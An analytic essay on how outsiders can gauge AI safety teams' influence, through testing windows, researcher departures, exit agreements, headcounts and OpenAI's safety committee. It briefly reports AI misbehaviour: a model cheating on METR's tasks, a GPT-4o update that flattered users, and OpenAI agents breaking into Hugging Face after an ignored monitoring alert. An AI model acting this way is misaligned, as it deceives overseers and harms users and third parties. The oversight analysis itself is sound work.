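This improvement probably reflects legal requirements more than the authority of safety teams. As the Future of Life Institute notes, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. California's law has applied since January 2026. Companies will usually comply whether their safety teams are strong or weak, so a report on launch day does little to distinguish them (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A late report would now be a worse sign than Google's was in 2025, because the company would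 be risking a penalty as well as criticism.

A report published on time can also describe very little testing. Apollo Research, an outside tester, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this candidly and on time in the system card, but the model launched without a conclusion from Apollo.

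### Weak teams, better tools and small updates

A short testing window could mean that nobody listens to the testers, or that they have better tools or a less novel model to examine. Automation could reasonably explain some of the change since GPT-4. A company can run a fixed set of questions overnight, and Sun Journal's account of GPT-4o shows how much a team can prepare before a model arrives. But if better tools fully explained a short window, the testers would finish and check their work before launch, and slower tests afterwards would rarely reveal anything serious.

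Automation helps less when a new model calls for a new experiment, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* reports that METR said it tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. The short window may have led METR to underestimate what the model could do.

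More testing time does not solve every problem either. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. It got about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust. Longer access would have given METR more chances to redesign the tasks, but it would not have settled how to count cheating.

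Some models also need less testing than others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited access may be enough for a minor update, and reserve the deepest access for a model with sharply higher capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 came only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so testers could perhaps reuse much of their earlier work. Judging this explanation requires knowing how much the model's abilities changed, which the version number may not reveal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later admitted that some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had by then become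 an important measure. More testing time would not have helped, since the testers had already noticed the problem.

A long testing window is just as ambiguous. GPT-4's testers may have had six months because OpenAI valued their work, or because it was still turning its model into a product. Charnock and colleagues note that long evaluations take up staff time and can interfere with a developer's release schedule. A company therefore gives up more by delaying a finished product for testing than by testing it while engineers are still fixing bugs. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need to know when the product was otherwise ready. Companies rarely publish that date, even when they announce a delay, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

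The most informative additional fact is whether the testers got their results while leadership could still easily change its plans. A nine-day test that finishes in time to trigger a fallback can matter more than a six-month test whose main result arrives after the launch. GPT-4o is a mixed case by this measure because the fallback was ready, but the persuasion result came too late for OpenAI to use it.

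A company can also receive a warning in time and not act on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff decided not to stop it, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

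## Departures: from Jan Leike in 2024 to Jacob Coxon in 2026

Safety researchers who lose an argument inside a company can accept the decision, keep arguing or quit. Outsiders seldom see anything but the resignations, so they often take one as a sign that the safety team has lost its influence. But two of the best-known resignations were very different. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work and left after a long disagreement with the company's leaders. Jacob Coxon, who helped build Anthropic's models, left after four months and said he had not seen the company compromise on safety.

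### Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch, that he was leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike immediately followed by posting "I resigned". Sutskever was much warmer, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "that is both safe and beneficial".

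Three days later, Leike explained on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that over the past years, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't name any launch he had tried to stop. His most concrete complaint was the shortage of compute, which Fortune's anonymous sources also described.

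OpenAI folded the Superalignment team's work into its wider research. The New York Times reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would take over Leike's role, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. Schulman was taking over after OpenAI had broken up Leike's separate team, which had a public claim on the company's chips, so the choice of a co-founder is weaker evidence of respect for the job than it appears.

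Sutskever was the more senior of the two, but his departure is weaker evidence about the safety team. After his failed vote to fire Altman, he would probably have left even if OpenAI had followed all of its safety team's advice. Leike's account is stronger evidence because he held the job in question and described a long-running dispute about priorities. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, which gave him some reason to speak badly of his old employer, but the other accounts of the shortage make that a poor explanation for his complaint.

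### The exit agreements

The same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed why so few former OpenAI employees had criticised the company. According to the passage of her report that Willison quotes, their exit agreement barred them from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

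Piper explained on X, in posts that a LessWrong commenter copied, that many OpenAI employees got more of their pay in equity units than in salary. The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel the units. Nobody she spoke to at the company had given that line much thought.

Altman apologised on X that Saturday. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed incorporation papers containing the relevant powers. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign papers they have not read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved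 to Anthropic, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also removed the non-disparagement clause, which banned criticism of the company, from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people with mutual clauses, under which the company had also promised not to criticise them. People who negotiated their exit terms are the most likely to have mutual clauses, and they are often senior, so some of the best-informed leavers may have stayed bound.

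Confidentiality duties also remained. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the signatories for offering few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though one would expect people bound by confidentiality to be vague.

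### How a ban on criticism distorts what the public hears

A ban like OpenAI's reduces the number of complaints and changes what outsiders should conclude when there are none. In an example with invented numbers, five safety researchers leave a company in a year. Each has a 40% chance of having left because leadership overruled the safety team if the team is weak, and a 5% chance if it is strong. Half the people who leave for that reason say so publicly when there is no ban, compared with a tenth when there is one. The reader initially considers a strong team and a weak team equally likely.

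| | Chance of at least one complaint, weak team | Chance of at least one complaint, strong team | Probability of a weak team after a complaint | Probability of a strong team after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | 67% | 12% | 85% | 73% |
| Ban on criticism | 18.5% | 2.5% | 88% | 54% |

A complaint is about equally strong evidence in both rows, but silence is almost no evidence when a ban is in place. Before May 2024, outsiders did not know that the bottom row applied, because departing employees could not mention the agreement. A reader who took the lack of complaints at face value would have had 73% confidence in a team when only 54% was warranted.

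The ban covered criticism but not praise, so a warm farewell from someone whose shares are at stake is weak evidence that all is well. Some LessWrong commenters dismissed Sutskever's message on these grounds, although nobody outside the company knew what he had signed. Another commenter replied that such a clause can explain silence but doesn't force anyone to offer praise, and that it would reflect badly on Sutskever if he didn't mean what he wrote. That seems right, so his message is slightly better evidence than silence would have been.

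Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, declined to sign the separation agreement and so could give his reason for leaving, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. Few people will risk most of their savings for the right to criticise an employer, and those who do are likely to be either very worried or already rich. A commenter on the same piece pointed to an American labour board ruling against such agreements, but thought it might apply only to collective bargaining rights. The terms may never have been enforceable in court, but they worked as long as leavers were unwilling to test them.

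### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

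Coxon worked on pretraining, not on a safety team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of data. The three years of research mentioned in the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) cover his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

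Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere. It also answers the suspicion that people talk of catastrophe to advertise how powerful a company's models are, since he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but he attacked OpenAI in the same post. His sincerity doesn't show how much he knew, though, and a pretraining researcher with four months at a company may never have attended a meeting where its safety team objected to something.

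Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His first-hand testimony about the mood inside Anthropic gives outsiders little reason to change their view of the safety team's authority in either direction.

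Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Hubinger kept his job. Another current Anthropic employee agreed with Coxon's post.

His reply shows that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic could publicly embarrass the company while it was preparing for a stock market listing. OpenAI's 2024 terms would have let it take equity from a former employee for saying something less damaging. But a company gives up less by letting researchers speak than by letting them stop a launch, and AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe, so it was acceptable to agree with Coxon about the danger. The admission that Anthropic had no plan was more awkward.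 A company that ignored its alignment team might still tolerate such a post, so the post is only slight evidence of a strong team.

Coxon and Hubinger held similar views of the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Whether someone resigns depends partly on whether they think they can do more good inside the company, which is a judgement about themselves as much as about the company.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2026

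Alex Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years when he left over Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. According to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), senior managers insisted that Google would not sign a deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner doubted them and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. The proposal went no further before Google signed a contract that, by Turner's account, lacked those restrictions.

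According to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Turner had no new job when he published the essay in July and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He said that without the deal he would probably have stayed only "a few more months", so the deal seems to have hastened his exit more than caused it.

Turner's account is more specific than Leike's, and Google could contradict it if the proposal or the assurances never existed. But reviewing military contracts was not part of a safety researcher's job. Turner was campaigning as an employee, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition he wrote. This is good evidence that Google's leaders felt free to ignore a safety researcher's advice about a sale. How they would treat a failed safety test before a launch is a separate question, and formal procedures exist for that.

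Two more researchers left Google DeepMind in September. Josh Engels, from its AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'*, 2026). Bilal Chughtai said that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). Weeks earlier, Google had moved its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the move as a threat to the team's access and independence. The two researchers' warnings were about the whole field, so they don't establish a link between the departures and the move.

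David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit by early October and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Someone in his position would know a lot about what the company chose to publish. But his argument is a proposal for how AI companies should work, and without details about OpenAI's own decisions, it is little evidence of who wins arguments there.

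### What to record about a departure

| Person | Role | On a safety team? | Known cost of leaving | Decision the person objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Yes, as co-leader | Unclear | None given |
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI's head of alignment | Yes, as co-leader | Unclear; he criticised OpenAI before it lifted the ban | General priorities and a shortage of compute |
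| Turner, 2026 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Yes | His salary, with no new job | Signing the Pentagon contract |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | No | Anthropic shares due to vest in two months | None; he saw no compromise on safety |

The most useful departure statements describe a specific case in which the company overruled its safety team, including what the team asked for, who refused and what the company did next. Such claims directly describe the team's authority and can be checked against launch dates, documents and other people's memories. None of the four reported that leadership had overridden a safety team's objection to a particular release.

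Seniority and role determine what a person could have seen. A head of alignment knows about refused requests for staff and chips, while a junior researcher on the same team may hear about them second-hand. The role recorded should be the one the person held during the dispute, since titles can change before someone leaves. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, had left the company by July 2026. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026) describes his move before leaving as one from making AI safer to imagining its future. A list of departures sorted by final job title could easily miss him.

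Knowing what someone gave up by resigning helps in judging their sincerity, but this is often hard to find out. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and their stock had presumably vested. Their warnings may be just as honest as Coxon's, but they gave up less by leaving and had probably seen more.

How a company replaces someone who resigns can be more informative about the safety team's authority than the resignation itself. If the company promptly appoints someone of equal rank, with the same team and the same access to the chief executive, the team may have lost little authority. If it leaves the post empty, or gives the duties to a manager who also has to ship products, the team has probably lost some, even if the person left for family reasons. Outsiders can sometimes find out how a head of team was replaced,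 but usually not how an ordinary researcher such as Turner was.

### Ordinary turnover and silent exits

AI researchers change jobs often, and many of the moves have nothing to do with safety. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, and by June 2026 he was leaving again, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three other senior researchers to start a company in which Google will invest. Turner had criticised Dean for staying at Google despite a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner then updated his essay to praise Dean for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked his exit to the Pentagon deal.

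Lists of departing safety staff mix different kinds of cases. A LessWrong commenter's list, compiled after Leike's resignation, includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking, and Pavel Izmailov, who had joined xAI. Even a resignation in protest may have little to do with a safety team. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with fears of an AI apocalypse. A fairer test would compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of other researchers at the same company.

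Silent departures cause the opposite error. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, but one of her most serious allegations became public only in May 2026, when her deposition was shown in court. She said that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Public resignations usually lack claims this specific, and this one came out because of a lawsuit, so anyone judging OpenAI by what departing staff said in 2024 would have missed it.

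Strong safety teams lose people too. Other employers want researchers who have worked on launch decisions, and governments have started hiring them. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind, apparently on good terms, to become research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and DeepMind soon reaffirmed that it would work with the institute. Researchers may also quit even when leadership listens to them, because they think that is not enough. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, a researcher there could decide to leave even after winning every argument about a launch.

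## Headcount: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

A safety team's headcount ought to measure its resources better than a list of resignations does, because it also reflects hiring and internal transfers. But frontier AI companies rarely publish headcounts. The best figures come from a former employee for OpenAI, the safety team itself for Google DeepMind, and anonymous sources for xAI. Anthropic and Meta do not seem to have published a comparable count.

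### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 of them remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, so most of the roughly fourteen departures are easy to check. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier and presumably relied on friends who still worked there. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record but gave no other number.

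His figure is the number of the original 30 who stayed, so the team may have been larger. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers in the meantime, it would have had 26, though losing nearly half of its experienced people would still have hurt.

Google DeepMind's figures show net growth, which can hide departures. In August 2024 its AGI Safety and Alignment team reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year, to about 1.9 times its original size. When a reader asked how many people that was, the team member who had calculated the growth answered that anything "between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one draws the boundaries. The top of that range is about 67% above the bottom, a bigger difference than either year's growth.

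The team advertised its growth in 2024, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes two years of research without giving a headcount or a growth rate. The omission may well mean that the team had grown more slowly, though the post was mainly about research and the team was recruiting for several roles that month. Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the team, mentions that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

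At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with the company's Grok chatbot, had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, February 2026). The article contrasts this with dozens of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper. Although the sources are anonymous, this is probably the most accurate of the three counts, because anyone who worked near such a small team would know how many people were on it.

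It is less clear how much of that team remained by early 2026. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had announced their departures in December. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Former staff told The Verge that the company had let its safety team go, and one called safety "a dead org" (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). But Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI was recruiting for safety jobs after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people.

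No later count for xAI seems to be public. Its new owner, SpaceX, is one of six companies that agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

| Company | Count | Period | Who supplied it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
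| OpenAI | About 16 remaining of about 30 | August 2024 | A former employee | People working on the safety of current models; possibly new hires |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | August 2024 | The team itself | People working on present-day safety and on resistance to attacks |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | Two anonymous sources | Data labellers; X's own safety teams |

### Who counts as safety staff

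Companies use "safety" for very different jobs, which can include alignment research, capability testing, content moderation, security engineering and policy work. A company that wants to look careful can count everyone in these jobs and report a larger safety headcount than a critic who counts only alignment researchers.

According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division in late 2023 with Superalignment, Preparedness and a third group, Safety Systems, which worked on deploying models safely. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with AGI, and acknowledged that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of current models. If Safety Systems was growing in 2024, OpenAI's total safety staff could have risen while his count fell.

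The range is widest at xAI. Its human data team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Most of that work is not about safety. But xAI's job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* includes handling appeals and supplying labelled data that reinforces the company's "rules and ethical alignment". If xAI counted all its labellers as safety staff, it could report a safety headcount in the hundreds without hiring anyone.

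The social network X shares an owner with xAI and gives its users access to Grok. Before Musk bought it in 2022, it had more than 100 engineers fighting spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. Wayt reports in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that the team had shrunk to fewer than 20 before X laid off half of them. These cuts are relevant to the sexualised images, which spread on X, but they don't indicate who tests whether Grok will help with cyberweapons.

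A narrow definition can also leave out people who contribute to safety. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's security teams with helping to build the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company, but a count of alignment researchers would not include those engineers. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the company's safety teams, includes people who ban accounts and make models harder to trick, and the 30-to-50 estimate excluded at least some of them.

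The most useful headcount for judging authority over a launch would cover only people whose findings could stop it, mostly those who test capabilities and those who check whether safeguards work. None of the three counts separates them from other staff. Comparing similar teams across companies, as the Washington Post did with xAI and its rivals, is the second-best method.

### A growing team with a shrinking share

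Suppose a hypothetical company grows from 800 people to 4,000 while its safety team grows from 30 to 45. The company can truthfully announce that its safety team is 50% larger, even though the team's share of staff fell from 3.75% to about 1.1%. The team would need 150 people to have kept its original share.

The relevant number depends on whom the company hired. If most of the 3,200 newcomers sell subscriptions, they create little extra work for the safety team. If the research staff only doubled, from 300 to 600, the number of researchers per safety employee rose from ten to about 13. The safety team would then have shrunk much less relative to research staff than to total staff. A fall in its share of total staff may reflect only the company's expansion into sales.

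It may be better to compare safety headcount with workload than with total staff. If the same company went from three major launches a year to twelve, its number of safety employees per launch would fall from ten to fewer than four. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described this kind of pressure in a July 2026 memo that WIRED obtained, telling staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". AI tools let each safety employee do more, but the people building the models have the same tools.

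None of the three real counts came with a total company headcount for the same date, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate what share of staff each one represents.

### When a company breaks up a team

By late 2026, most news about OpenAI's safety staff concerned reorganisations, which can change a team's position without changing headcount. After Superalignment ended in May 2024, the next group to close was AGI Readiness, which Miles Brundage left that October. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work went to the new chief economist and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. In early 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

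Whether OpenAI's Mission Alignment team counts toward safety headcount also depends on how safety staff are defined. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which sounds closer to communications than to testing. But according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), OpenAI had described the work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the staff.

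In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff on other teams. OpenAI denied this through a spokesperson, who told TNW that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks but disagree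 about whether that arrangement is still a team. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it had already told Obsolete that it spread preparedness work across several teams, with its Safety Advisory Group handling governance (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). The July 2026 change may therefore have been smaller than the headlines implied.

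There is a good argument for spreading safety staff across a company. Specialists who sit with the engineers can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may write warnings that nobody reads. Google DeepMind has also moved in this direction. Shah and Farquhar report that in 2024 their team did much of the work on severe risks from Google's models, and that this work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". They present this as growth, which is more believable because their central team survived and was hiring, though they were describing their own success.

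The case against dispersing safety specialists is that they usually answer to managers with products to ship. When a manager has to choose between a test and a deadline, there is no head of safety to object. There may also be nobody responsible for adding up several moderate risks. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams that let them work on similar projects, so they could continue only as long as their new managers agreed.

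Integration and demotion look much the same from outside on the day of the announcement, but evidence that distinguishes them emerges over the following year. If the company meant to integrate the work, the same specialists should still be doing it after two or three launches, and the company should be replacing those who leave. Its system cards should contain dangerous-capability tests at least as thorough as before, and one named person should be able to combine the results and take them to leadership. If the company meant to demote the team, the specialists will gradually move into product work or resign, and tests will disappear from the reports without explanation.

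The early evidence on Preparedness is mildly favourable. OpenAI named the person in charge, and in August it slowed Astra's development because of the model's cyber capabilities, so somebody was still running the tests and reporting bad results. But the slowdown came only days or weeks after the reported break-up, and the old team had probably done much of the preparation, so later models are a better test of the new arrangement.

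### Capacity without influence

A very small team is strong evidence of weakness. Three people cannot properly test a frontier model for help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception while also checking the safeguards. They are unlikely to find a serious problem in time, so leadership's willingness to listen would make little difference.

A larger team is much weaker evidence of strength than a very small team is of weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of strong safety teams and 20% of weak ones have fewer than five people. A reader who gives a team a 50% chance of being strong would drop to about 9% on learning that it has fewer than five people. Learning that it has five or more would raise the estimate only to 55%, because most weak teams are that large too. Superalignment had well over five people and still struggled to get compute.

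Hiring more researchers may not help if a company can use only a few of their ideas. Shah told Wiblin that Google has many ways to make Gemini safer but can implement only a few at a time, because any change may damage something else, such as the model's speed or its command of other languages. He suggested that outsiders think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. On this account, the number of changes a safety team gets into the finished model would be a better indicator of its authority than its headcount.

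Headcount also does not show what happens to employees who object. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained about the company's neglect of safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a presentation on the subject to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). xAI's headcount would have fallen by one whether the company fired him for his complaints or for poor work.

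## Power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

An employee who thinks a launch is unsafe has a better chance of stopping it if someone above the chief executive can say no. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has that power. It is a small panel of board members led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When the committee began in 2024 it could only give advice, but by late 2025 it could halt a release. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice. The public does not know which models it delayed, or for how long.

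### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and three other directors led it, and five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. The committee could hardly act as a check on Altman, because he would help write its advice and then consider it as a member of the full board.

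The review led OpenAI to redesign the committee, as it announced on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the employees left, and the committee became an independent board committee with Kolter as chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The committee could now delay a release together with the full board, but the wording didn't make clear whether its four members could do so alone.

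The committee had also reviewed OpenAI's safety assessment of o1, the model that many teams reportedly thought was not ready. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days before announcing the redesign, so the old committee, which included Altman, presumably carried out any review before that launch.

A year later, OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit that controls the company, set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the most forcefully worded public document about the committee. It allows the committee to halt a release even when the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider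 only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

| Date | Document | Operative wording | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Announcement of the committee | "making recommendations to the full Board" | The full board |
| September 2024 | Announcement of the redesign | "authority to delay a release", held "along with the full board" | The committee and the board, perhaps only together |
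| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "the Board may reverse a decision" | The board |
| October 2025 | California agreement | "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | The committee |

The last row may be less of a change than it looks. Kolter told a reporter that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and the California text describes the power to halt releases as an existing one. The board defined the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which would settle whether the committee already had this power, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

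California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt launches, which works only if the committee notices a problem and acts in time. A launch that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee grants it. But the contract is not public either, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval.

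OpenAI's management cannot overrule the committee under these terms. The nonprofit's full board probably could, since a board that sets up a committee by resolution can usually change its powers the same way. The nonprofit would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, but it would not need his permission. He could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the agreement gives him no power to stop a model himself.

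Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, while the committee's other three members also sit on the corporation's. Most of the committee must therefore ignore shareholders when judging a model's safety, but also help run a company that has shareholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have at least one more director who sits only on its board within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not named one, with about a month left. Two new directors had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

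### The approval chain

OpenAI's staff and management settle most launch decisions first, so the committee doesn't need to use its veto. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how they make these decisions. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring and was still in effect in September 2026, although OpenAI had said in August that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond" it.

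The process begins with automated tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model needs protections, they also write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

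The advisory group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to launch and how much of the remaining risk to accept. It can also act without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster", or block a launch by withholding its opinion. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final say within the group.

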